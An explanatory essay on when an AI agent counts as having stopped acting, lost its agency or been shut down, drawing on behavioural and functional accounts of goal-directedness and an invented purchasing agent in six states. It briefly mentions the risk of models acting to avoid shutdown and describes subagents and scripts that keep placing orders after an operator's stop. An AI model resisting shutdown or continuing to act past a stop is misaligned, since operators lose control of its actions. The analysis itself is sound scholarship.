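# When an AI system counts as having lost its agency or been shut down

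## What it means to ask whether an AI system has stopped being an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that selects actions in pursuit of goals. Most agents in use today combine a language model, which takes in text and produces text in reply, with ordinary software that carries out the actions the model's output calls for, such as sending an email, running a program, or paying an invoice. People suspend these systems, cut off their access to accounts, or delete them, and faults occasionally destroy parts of them. Some parts often keep running after others have ended. It is then unclear whether an agent is still there and whether anyone has shut it down, which may be separate questions.

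The question is unclear partly because some authors use "agency" to mean a capacity and others use it to mean the exercise of that capacity. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture is capable of that process. In this usage, a system can be an agent even when the process isn't happening, much as a swimmer sitting on a bench is still a swimmer.

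### Three questions inside "has it stopped?"

Someone who asks whether a system has stopped may want to know whether it is acting now (the activity question), whether it could still act (the capacity question), or whether that particular agent still exists (the identity question).

Whether a system is acting, whether it can act, and whether it is still the same agent are separate questions. Chai and Railton give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering about, starts up at intervals to check for dust, and turns itself on or off as the dust level varies. They count it as a modest sort of agent. When it is sitting on its dock, it is not acting, but it could act, and it is the same vacuum as yesterday. If the owner takes out the battery, it is still not acting, but now it cannot start unless the owner puts the battery back. Suppose the owner instead resets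 it to factory settings, which wipes the map, and an hour later it is moving around the living room again. It is acting and plainly able to act, yet there is some reason to say that the agent which had learned the room is gone.

Whether a system still has the capacity to act also depends on how much outside help is allowed. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, calls a system minimally autonomous if it can propel itself into behaviour, and points out that ChatGPT, unlike an animal, starts acting only once someone gives it a prompt. If being able to act means being able to start unaided, a chatbot between prompts cannot act, and never could. If it means being able to act when prompted, the chatbot can act. If the help can include an engineer and a new server, even a system stored as a file on a disk can act. The claim that a system can still act is therefore not very informative unless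 it specifies how much help is assumed.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask what separates one AI agent from another and under what conditions an agent persists over time, which are the questions about identity that philosophers ask about persons. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists changes that an AI conversation partner might or might not survive, including being moved to other hardware, being switched to a different model, having its model's parameters edited, and being interrupted. It adds that an average user may feel able to recognise Claude, Anthropic's model, without knowing whether Claude would survive any of these changes.

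Continuous activity does not show that the same agent is still present either. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments on agents with an assigned persona, kept in place by their standing instructions. An agent could lose the persona, then resume a seemingly appropriate conversation while identifying itself as the underlying model. The experiments cover only one model family and one type of failure, and a system's statements about its own identity are weak evidence of which agent it is. Still, the results give a reason not to assume that a continuing conversation involves the same agent throughout.

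### The parts of a present-day agent

At the centre is a model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes it as a function,

$$y = LM_m(c),$$

where $c$ is the context that goes in and $y$ the output that comes out. The weights are the stored numbers that fix this function. On their own they are a file and do nothing, and one set of weights can serve a great many users at once. If an operator takes them away, every part that calls the model fails at its next call, while programs that never call it carry on.

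An instance is one running use of the model, with its own context and memory. The context is the text supplied at each call, which includes instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier actions. Stored memory consists of notes or logs that outlast the context. An operator can delete either while the model keeps running, but the agent then loses its current task or whatever it had recorded. An instance need not run on one machine. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) observes that a model often runs across several chips and that successive inputs in one conversation go to different servers, so no single piece of hardware maps neatly onto the conversation. From similar considerations, the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that our conversation partners are virtual entities tied to threads of memory, rather than the abstract model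 or the hardware.

The harness is the program that repeatedly calls the model and carries out the actions it chooses. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a typical one. After an initial set-up, the harness assembles the state of the conversation, calls the model, and routes the output either to a tool or to a final delivery. If the output goes to a tool, the harness collects the result, condenses the context if it has grown too long, and repeats the loop. A final delivery ends the loop, so an agent built this way stops at the end of every job without being damaged.

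Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, names four necessary elements of a harness and considers what happens when each is removed. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, and Macedo classes it as a generator rather than an agent. Without tools, the model cannot perceive or change anything outside its own context. Without context management, long tasks break down as old material accumulates. Without control mechanisms (limits, and checks that do not rely on the model's obedience), the system still acts, but nobody can verify what it did or contain it. Because Macedo is defining harnesses, an element on this list may not be essential to an agent. A system that loses its control mechanisms is still an agent, though there is one less means of stopping it.

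Tools need credentials, the passwords and tokens that let a program use an account. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps these in a vault. A separate program fetches them when a tool needs them, and the harness never handles them. If an operator revokes the credentials, everything else keeps running, so the model can still choose purchases, but they will fail.

A scheduled job is a program that the operating system starts at set times. An agent with permission to write files and run commands can create one, and the job can then run without the model or the harness unless its own code calls them. An agent may also be able to start subagents. *RocketSmith* (2026), which describes an agent system for designing and manufacturing rockets, defines a subagent as a child instance with its own context, instructions and subset of tools, started by a parent that later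 receives a summary of the result. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* has separate operations for starting, listing, waiting for and terminating subagents. Whether ending the parent also ends its subagents depends on how the engineers built the system.

Anthropic's engineers first put an agent's event log, harness and workspace for running code in a single container (a sealed-off environment on a server), so when the container failed, the session was lost. They then separated the three so that each could fail or be replaced without affecting the others. If a harness crashes in the newer design, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event. Between the crash and the restart, nothing is acting, but everything needed to continue is still there. The identity question is whether the agent that resumes is the same one.

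### A purchasing agent in six states

In an invented example, a mid-sized firm uses an agent to buy supplies. A harness calls a model in a loop. The firm trained its own version of the model and keeps the weights on its own servers. The agent has a notes file on suppliers and prices, and credentials for the firm's payment account. Some weeks ago, it wrote a script that runs every night without calling the model, compares the stock with fixed minimum levels, and reorders whatever is short. The agent also has two subagents, one that collects quotes and one that follows up on late deliveries. Each runs as a separate process, calls the model itself, and can place orders.

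| State | What has happened | What still runs |
|---|---|---|
| PAUSED | The operator suspended the whole system, script and subagents included, halfway through an order for office chairs. Its context and notes are saved. | Nothing, until someone resumes it |
| IDLE | The last task is finished. The model is loaded and no request is running. | The model server and the harness, both waiting; the subagents have finished and the script is not due for hours |
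| DEGRADED | A fault has disabled planning. The model answers single requests but produces no plans and revises none. | The nightly script, still buying |
| PARTLY STOPPED | The operator ended the main process and took the script off the schedule. | Both subagents, still calling the model and placing orders |
| STORED | The operator turned everything off and kept one backup of the weights, context, notes, script and settings. | Nothing |
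| ERASED | The operator deleted every copy, including the backup. | Nothing |

A supplier waiting for an order could not tell PAUSED, STORED and ERASED apart. In PAUSED, a command would be enough to get an order. In STORED, the system would first have to be restored onto working machines, and in ERASED there is nothing to restore. ERASED is possible here only because the firm holds its own weights. A firm that rents a model from a provider can delete its notes and its harness, but the provider will still use the weights to serve other customers.

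### Who needs an answer

The operator needs an answer most urgently. Somebody in finance has called to say that the buying must stop, and she needs to know whether anything will spend money tonight. DEGRADED and PARTLY STOPPED are both emergencies for her, whether or not a reorder script counts as an agent. She should also read "could it still act" broadly, since a colleague may resume a PAUSED system by mistake. But it is hard for her to tell which state the system is in. In Anthropic's single-container design, engineers watched sessions through an event stream in which a harness bug, a lost packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find out which had occurred, someone had to open a command line inside a container that often held customers' data. Those engineers were looking for faults, but an operator checking a stop has much the same problem, because a system can be silent in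 several different states.

A court judges acts after the fact. Suppose one of the subagents ordered nine thousand chairs, and the whole system is STORED or ERASED by the time of the hearing. Arbel and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a swarm of AI systems breaks into a neighbour's network and some of the systems cease to exist months before investigators arrive. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each act to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that a penalty can fall on the one that acted. The agent's later fate hardly matters for thin identification, provided that logs survive. To show why thick identification matters, they describe twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment never deters Betty. A penalty on an ERASED agent fails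 for a simpler reason, because there is no agent left to deter.

Under the thick project, the meaning of "shutdown" also depends on which unit is treated as the agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that if all instances of a model share their goals, ending one conversation shuts down nothing that matters to those goals. If each conversation is an agent with its own goals, ending it shuts down something that matters to them. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because of the risk that models act to avoid shutdown, and Arbel and colleagues argue that this policy will not have the desired effect if weights are the wrong unit. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom they quote, takes the key question to be how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. A court that follows him can stop at thin identification.

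Another person may ask whether ending the system could harm it. That depends on whether the system is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count for its own sake, and agency may help determine whether it is one. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) allows that some people might consider even basic agency, the ability to perceive an environment and act on it, to be enough, but bases its own case on a more demanding kind. The operator can ignore the difference between PAUSED and ERASED until morning, but for this person it is almost all that matters. The nightly purchases in DEGRADED would do little to reassure her, since a script that compares stock levels with a list could run for years after anything with interests had gone.

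### Three families of account

All of these people need some view of what makes a system an agent. On behavioural accounts, the pattern of a system's actions determines whether it is an agent. On functional accounts, it depends on what the system's internal states do and how its behaviour would change if circumstances changed. Architectural accounts require certain parts, organised in a certain way. There may be no sharp moment when a system loses its agency. Dung scores agency on five dimensions and Chai and Railton on seven, so a system can drop on one and hold steady on the rest.

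## Behavioural accounts: judging by what the system does

The best-known behavioural account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. One who takes the design stance expects it to work as its makers intended. One who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. For Dennett, it makes sense to call something an agent when the intentional stance is the most useful way to predict what it will do.

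Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows that curve. Their example of a game-playing computer is the policy network of AlphaGo, the part of DeepMind's Go program that proposes moves. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of weights that look arbitrary, but "it wants to win" is very short and predicts a good deal of its play. A thermostat falls in between, because the mechanical description, "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the setting".

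AlphaGo's network takes in a board and returns a move, and it plays well even without searching through future positions. On this view, a system can still be an agent after losing its ability to plan ahead, as long as its behaviour is still predictable from a goal.

One reason to judge a system by its behaviour is that we already judge people and animals this way, whose inner workings we mostly cannot see. The approach also applies to any system, however it is built, which helps when engineers can replace the model or the harness of a running agent. It suits operators too, who mainly want to know what the system will do next. A critic may object that a system could behave exactly as if it had a goal without having one. Defenders of Dennett's view can ask what anyone could predict from knowing that the system really had the goal. If the answer is nothing, it is hard to see how anyone could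 find out that the system no longer really had it.

### Agents and devices as rival explanations

"More useful" is vague, so Orseau and colleagues replace it with a calculation. An observer watches a system receive an input and return an output at each time step, and considers two kinds of hypothesis about it. A device hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of each output from what has happened so far, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent hypothesis combines a utility function, which scores outcomes, with the prediction that the system will usually take an action that leads to the best score.

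The observer works out how probable the recorded outputs were under each device rule, then averages these probabilities, with more weight on rules that seemed plausible beforehand. The average, $M_d$, is the likelihood of the record if the system is a device. The same procedure over utility functions gives $M_g$, the likelihood if it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues give each class a prior probability of one half, so Bayes' rule reduces to

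$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

A class can contain a rule that fits the record perfectly and still have a lower likelihood than another class, because a class's likelihood is an average over all its rules. A class that could fit almost any record therefore predicts each particular record less well.

They tried this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where an experimenter steers a triangle. The device rules use only the last move and the kind of cell in front, which gives 24 possible situations and more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The agent hypotheses have four possible goals, one for each balloon. They allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent makes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move otherwise, and the calculation averages over $\varepsilon$. The numbers below are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower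 number means a better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| A roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changing target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
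| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

A gap of $g$ between the columns means odds of $e^g$ to 1. For the straight run, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but its odds are almost 100,000 to 1 because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident.

The change of target matters most for systems that people alter or damage. The figure of 30.30 comes from agent hypotheses that allow the goal to change, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. If the goal has to stay fixed for the whole path, the agent figure rises to 92.14 and the device hypotheses fit better. An observer who used fixed-goal hypotheses and saw a purchasing agent switch objectives would conclude that it had never been much of an agent.

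Neither class predicts the random moves well, but the posterior probability of a device is still 0.92 because the method allows only those two classes. The paths are also short, and they come from a toy world where the observer knows the candidate goals in advance. The calculation gives sensible results there, but this does not show that it would work on a firm's purchasing system.

### How much a goal explains

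MacDermott, Fox and colleagues also start from Dennett in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), but they compare the goal with chance instead of with a rival device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

In their running example, a mouse stands at the centre of a grid with cheese to its left or its right. It observes where the cheese is and moves. The observer draws a causal model containing the position of the cheese, the mouse's move, and whether it gets the cheese, and supposes that the move serves to get the cheese. The next step is to model how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave. MacDermott and colleagues do not want to assume a perfect one. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, they therefore take the policy (the rule giving the probability of each action in each situation)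 that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. "As random as possible" means having the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and this keeps the observer from assuming anything beyond the goal. The score of the mouse's actual policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

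where $\pi'$ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for the utility function $U$, $D$ over the decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at a decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options. In words, the observer finds the goal-based model that best predicts the actual choices, then subtracts the accuracy of uniform guessing.

Random behaviour scores 0, and so does any behaviour that cannot affect the utility. A policy gets the top score if it always takes the uniquely best action or always takes the uniquely worst one, since consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the scores of worse-than-random policies negative.

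For a series of decisions, each maximum-entropy policy makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ measures how good the action is in the long run and $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. The policy is random at $\beta=0$ and approaches optimal as $\beta$ grows. The algorithm starts with some $\beta$ and compares the real system's average utility with that of the maximum-entropy policy for that $\beta$. It raises $\beta$ if the real system does better, lowers it if the real system does worse, and repeats. Accuracy is a concave function of $\beta$, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. If the goal is unknown, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with $\beta$. It may then settle on a utility function that isn't the best one, so the result is only a lower bound.

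MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent has to cross from the top left corner to the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. The researchers varied $\varepsilon$, the probability that the agent acts at random. Measured against the true reward, MEG fell from 2.4 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ to 0.20 at 0.5 and 0.001 at 0.8. Measured without assuming a known goal, it fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.10 at the same values of $\varepsilon$.

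In a second experiment, the agent was always optimal but the goal grew from one square to four. The score against the true reward dropped from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. With an unknown goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal explained that behaviour better than the true one.

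The two experiments suggest that a little randomness can greatly reduce the score. An optimal agent with one goal square scored 37.8, and an agent with $\varepsilon=0.1$ scored 2.4, a drop of more than 90% if the settings were otherwise the same. This is probably because, under the goal-based model, serious mistakes should be rarer than minor ones, but this agent is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. A random fault could have the same effect on a system that still gets most of its decisions right.

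### Losing a goal by degrees

Suppose that the purchasing agent repeatedly chooses between two suppliers of the same goods, and its goal is to buy from the cheaper one. A fault is slowly corrupting its choices, so that it picks the cheaper supplier with probability $p$. Let the right choice have utility $+1$ and the wrong one $-1$. Each goal-based model then picks the right supplier with some probability $q$, and MEG is the largest value, over all $q$, of

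$$p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)+\log 2.$$

The best $q$ is $p$ itself. With logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits, the score is

$$1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H(p)$ is the binary entropy of $p$. For a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the formula gives 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues work out the same case with natural logarithms and get 0.19 nats, which is the same amount.

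MEG can also measure evidence, since it is the average amount by which each choice favours the goal over chance. The last column below shows the average number of choices, rounded up, that an observer needs to see before the evidence favours the goal over a coin toss by 20 to 1.

| Probability of the right choice | Score in bits | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 23 |
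| 0.6 | 0.03 | 149 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

The first errors lower the score the most. A drop in accuracy from 1 to 0.9 removes almost half of the score, while a drop from 0.6 to 0.5 removes 0.03. But the curve is smooth, and no point on it marks the end of agency.

A threshold of zero works badly because an agent with $p=0.51$ would still qualify, though an observer would need about 15,000 choices to distinguish it from a coin toss. The score also rises as $p$ falls below 0.5, so an agent that always buys from the more expensive supplier because of a sign error scores a full bit. A threshold at half the maximum score, which falls at about $p=0.89$, would be arbitrary. A threshold on the total score over many decisions is no better, because the total grows with the number of decisions and so favours busy systems.

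The operator can still set a practical threshold for switching the agent off, perhaps the point where its wrong orders start to cost more than it saves. That threshold will change with the price of chairs. When describing the system's agency, it is more accurate to say that it has lost four-fifths of its score than to give a date on which it stopped being an agent.

### Silence

In the calculation of Orseau and colleagues, an empty record has a likelihood of 1 whether or not the system is an agent, so the probability that it is an agent stays at one half. If the observer has last month's orders, and those made agency almost certain, the probability stays that high even if the system has since been erased, because nothing after the orders has lowered it.

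However, silence can sometimes be evidence. If stock runs low, the system receives a report of this, and no order follows, the observer can count "no order" as an output. A system trying to keep the firm supplied would be unlikely to produce that output, and each further day without an order makes it less likely. To use this evidence, the observer needs hypotheses that allow a system to change from an agent into a device partway through, much as the triangle could change its target. The observer may then conclude that nothing is pursuing the goal at present, without knowing why the system is silent.

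Inactivity can also be the right choice, which a crude test may miss. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish policies that maximise some reward from random ones in small artificial decision problems. The most informative feature was whether a policy stays where it is, and policies that were rated more goal-directed stayed put less. A test of that kind would give a lower rating to an IDLE purchasing agent, even if the agent was idle because its stockroom was full.

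A defender of the behavioural account may answer that the observer should judge the policy, of which the record is only a sample. A PAUSED agent then keeps its score, because it would go on choosing the cheaper supplier if someone resumed it. This seems right, but it makes the account less behavioural. A record of what a system has done doesn't include what it would do after a restart, so the observer has to intervene to find out, and functional accounts start from that kind of test.

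### Trying and failing

At $p=0.5$, the purchasing agent may have no preference between the suppliers, or it may be aiming for the cheaper one and misreading the price list. MEG is 0 in both cases. To separate them, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure performance relative to ability:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0},$$

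where $R$ is the system's average performance, $R_0$ that of random choice, and $R_c$ the best performance that its capabilities would allow. A score of 1 means that it uses everything it has.

The hard part is finding $R_c$. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into subtasks, tested each subtask alone, and simulated how well a model would do if it applied the same skill to the whole task. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, with an error of around 10% each time. The subtask tested alone is estimating the height of a single block.

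Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took these tests in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted in its reasoning that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. The length of the text the models had to process did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its abilities. Newer models have replaced all eight, and the tests covered only the goal in the prompt. Still, the results show that an observer can distinguish lack of ability from lack of effort.

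This measure is undefined for a system that can do no better than chance, which is when somebody asking whether its agency has ended would most want an answer. If the supplier choices are scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, chance gives 0.5. A damaged agent that can manage 0.75 at best, and does so, has a GD of 1. If it could have managed 0.95, its GD would be 0.56. It seems fair to give full marks to a damaged system that is doing its best. But as its best falls towards 0.5, the top and bottom of the fraction both approach zero, and at 0.5 the score is 0/0.

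Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, look at mistakes more directly. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids presented as text. It made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. They then trained a probe, a small network that reconstructs a map of the grid from the model's internal activations, and checked the wrong moves against that map. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. Many of the failures therefore look like the model pursuing its goal with an inaccurate map.

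The link between the map and the model's moves may not be causal, because changing the activations in a single layer where the probe reads them did not change what the model did. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to show that a system is goal-directed. A follower of Dennett could accept the map as another way to help predict what the model does, but nobody could have discovered it by watching the moves.

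### Whose frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we must choose a frame of reference before we can say whether a system is an agent. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to its inputs in light of those goals. They argue that each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not determine.

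For the purchasing agent in PARTLY STOPPED, a boundary around the main process contains nothing that acts, while a boundary around everything the firm deployed contains two subagents that are placing orders. The source of the nightly purchases might be the script or the agent that wrote it weeks ago, depending on which causes the observer includes. Goals are too easy to find. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. The script orders different things on different nights, but its rule never changes, so the observer has to decide whether this counts as adaptation.

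The formal measures need such choices too. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy without randomness gets the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, so measuring how far a language model is directed towards its own text would be pointless. Orseau and colleagues found that a prior which penalises slow computations can make everything look like an agent, because agent hypotheses get the best action without being penalised for the computation needed to find it. They suggest choosing a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate.

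*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. If someone takes away the cheese, all of the mouse's strategies are equally good, and wandering can't be distinguished from searching. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 when there is no cheese, which is acceptable if the score measures only evidence of goal-directedness. But this has the strange consequence for the firm that if the operator revokes the payment credentials, MEG immediately drops to 0 with respect to completed purchases and stays the same with respect to attempted purchases.

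They also ask how finely to describe a goal. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three. The wrong description can hide a goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids, the model picked it up on 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who tested only for the official goal would have counted those moves as mistakes.

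Dennett's followers can accept most of this, because usefulness for prediction was always relative to a predictor. Once an observer fixes the boundary, the goal and the alternatives, the record determines the verdict, and some frames predict far better than others. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible rule for choosing frames but leave open which rules are defensible. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept the measures as useful tools in suitable settings, if researchers state their assumptions up front.

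Judging whether a system has stopped is also easier than judging whether it was ever an agent, because it involves comparing the system at two times. If the observer uses the same frame both times, a fall in the score reflects a change in the system or its surroundings, even if the frame was odd. This does not help two people who began with different frames. In PARTLY STOPPED, the operator and a supplier's lawyer might draw different boundaries and still predict the next order equally well.

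### Verdicts on the six states

Suppose the purchasing agent's boundary encloses everything the firm deployed, and its goal is to keep the firm supplied at low cost. The verdicts still depend on whether the observer judges the system by what it has done since entering the state or by what it would do.

| State | By what it has done | By what it would do |
|---|---|---|
| PAUSED | No verdict | Agent, if someone may resume it |
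| IDLE | No verdict until a task arrives | Agent |
| DEGRADED | Borderline | A weaker agent, or none |
| PARTLY STOPPED | Agent | Agent |
| STORED | No verdict | Agent, if someone may restore it |
| ERASED | No verdict | Not an agent |

PARTLY STOPPED is the clearest case. The main process has ended, but the subagents still compare quotes and chase late deliveries, and their actions would be hard to predict with a fixed rule. Ending the main process makes no difference to the firm's bank balance.

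In DEGRADED, the nightly script resembles a thermostat. "Reorder whatever is below its minimum" describes it as a device and "keep the stock above its minimum" describes it as an agent, but the two descriptions are equally short and predict the same orders. Price changes can help decide between them. If a supplier triples its prices, a system that was trying to keep costs down would look elsewhere, but the script will pay the higher price. Over a few months of changing prices, the device description should predict the orders better. The model is harder to judge because it still answers single requests. It may be as good as ever at choosing the better of two quotes, and AlphaGo's network showed that good choices can count as agency without any planning. The system would then contain a modest agent that answers questions and a device that places the orders.

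## Functional accounts: judging by how the system would respond to change

Functional accounts look at what a system's internal states do, so they rely on experiments that change the system's circumstances. For example, an engineer can triple a price and see whether the purchasing agent's nightly script still pays it, instead of waiting for the price to rise on its own. If a system keeps track internally of what its actions lead to and chooses accordingly, its behavior should change when those consequences change. A system without such internal states may do sensible things for years and keep doing them after they have stopped making sense.

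### Adapting when the consequences change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not count, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

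Kenton and colleagues use the rock example to object to Orseau and colleagues' calculation, which considers only what a system has done and may therefore attribute a goal to a system whose behavior fits one by chance. They add that the calculation reveals little when a system makes a single choice between two options, because no description of a goal could be shorter than a description of the choice itself. An experiment can still show whether the system would choose differently under different conditions.

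Their main example is another mouse looking for cheese, this time on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right ($D$). With probability $p=0.75$ it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side; its final position is $X$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$, and the mouse gets a utility ($U$) of 1 for finding it. If it goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

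$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.7,$$

so a mouse that knows the odds goes right. If the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, the same formula gives 0.3, and the mouse should go left.

The causal graph of a single run is $D\to X\to U$. Kenton and colleagues add a second layer, with a node for the rule behind each variable: the mouse's decision rule ($\tilde D$), the slipperiness of the ice ($\tilde X$), and the usual position of the cheese ($\tilde U$). Most of these rules don't respond to one another. Ice doesn't become more slippery because somebody moved the cheese. But the mouse's decision rule does respond to the cheese's usual position, so the graph has an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. The method recognises an agent by this arrow from the outcome back to the choice.

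The experiment works only if the mouse can find out about the change. If someone secretly moves the cheese for a single run, the mouse will go the wrong way, but that is no evidence that it isn't an agent. The experimenter has to keep the cheese in its new place over many runs so that the mouse can learn, whereas she could just explain the change to a person.

She also needs to check that the mouse is responding for the sake of the outcome, so she makes its choices have no effect on where it goes, for example by putting it on a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse was changing its choices to get cheese, the position of the cheese should no longer affect them.

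### A penalty on every order

Suppose the firm uses 1,200 boxes of paper a year. Storing a box for a year costs £6, and each order costs £4 in delivery. Small orders save on storage and large ones save on delivery. If $N$ is the number of boxes used in a year, $K$ the cost of placing an order, and $h$ the cost of storing a box, the cheapest order size is

$$Q=\sqrt{\frac{2NK}{h}},$$

which comes to 40 boxes, or 30 orders a year. The agent worked this out when it wrote the nightly script, so both of them order 40 boxes at a time.

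The operator now adds a notice to the agent's instructions that, from Monday, every order of any size will incur a £96 penalty. This raises $K$ to £100 and the cheapest order size to 200 boxes. The intact agent should start placing fewer, larger orders. The script will keep ordering 40 boxes at a time, which now costs £3,120 a year in orders and storage, compared with £1,200 for ordering 200 at a time.

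It is fair to fail the script even though it can't read notices. The only way to inform it is for someone to rewrite its code, and then that person would have done the adapting.

A damaged agent might adapt only partly. If it raised its orders to 100 boxes, it would pay £1,500 a year and make 84% of the possible saving. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct graph, but they assume, among other things, that agents always respond optimally. A damaged system may not, so it is worth measuring how much it adapts as well as whether it adapts at all.

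The size of the penalty also matters, because the test can detect an agent only if the change gives the agent a reason to act differently. A penalty of 10 pence would raise the cheapest order size from 40 boxes to about 40.5, so an intact agent would behave just like the script.

The agent might also pass for the wrong reason. Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that language models may adapt for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. Perhaps the agent orders less often whenever it reads the word "penalty". The operator can check this by telling it that the finance department has already settled this month's deliveries and penalties, and that nothing it orders will affect them. It should then respond the same way to a notice of a £96 penalty as to one of £1. If it still cuts back for the larger penalty, it was reacting to the wording. Ward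 ascribes agency to a system to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals, so one successful test with paper would be only weak evidence of agency.

### A policy that can no longer change

A thermostat fails this kind of test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions earn. The policy stops changing when training ends, so it can't adapt to new consequences, and the agent is the training process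 rather than the policy it produced.

The weights of the purchasing agent's model don't change either, but the intact system does change its orders when it reads about the penalty. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that a language model can adjust its responses to the conversation so far without any change to its parameters. If fixed weights disqualify a system from being an agent, this one was never an agent, and the fault in DEGRADED didn't destroy any agency.

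Whether the policy is fixed depends on what "policy" means. The complete rule that assigns an output to every possible context stays the same for as long as the weights do, but the way the system places orders given what it has been reading changed on Monday. The second meaning seems better for this purpose, because a person presumably also has, at any moment, a complete set of dispositions to respond to whatever she might hear next, and nobody concludes that she is unable to adapt. The thermostat is different because it can't take in anything it is told.

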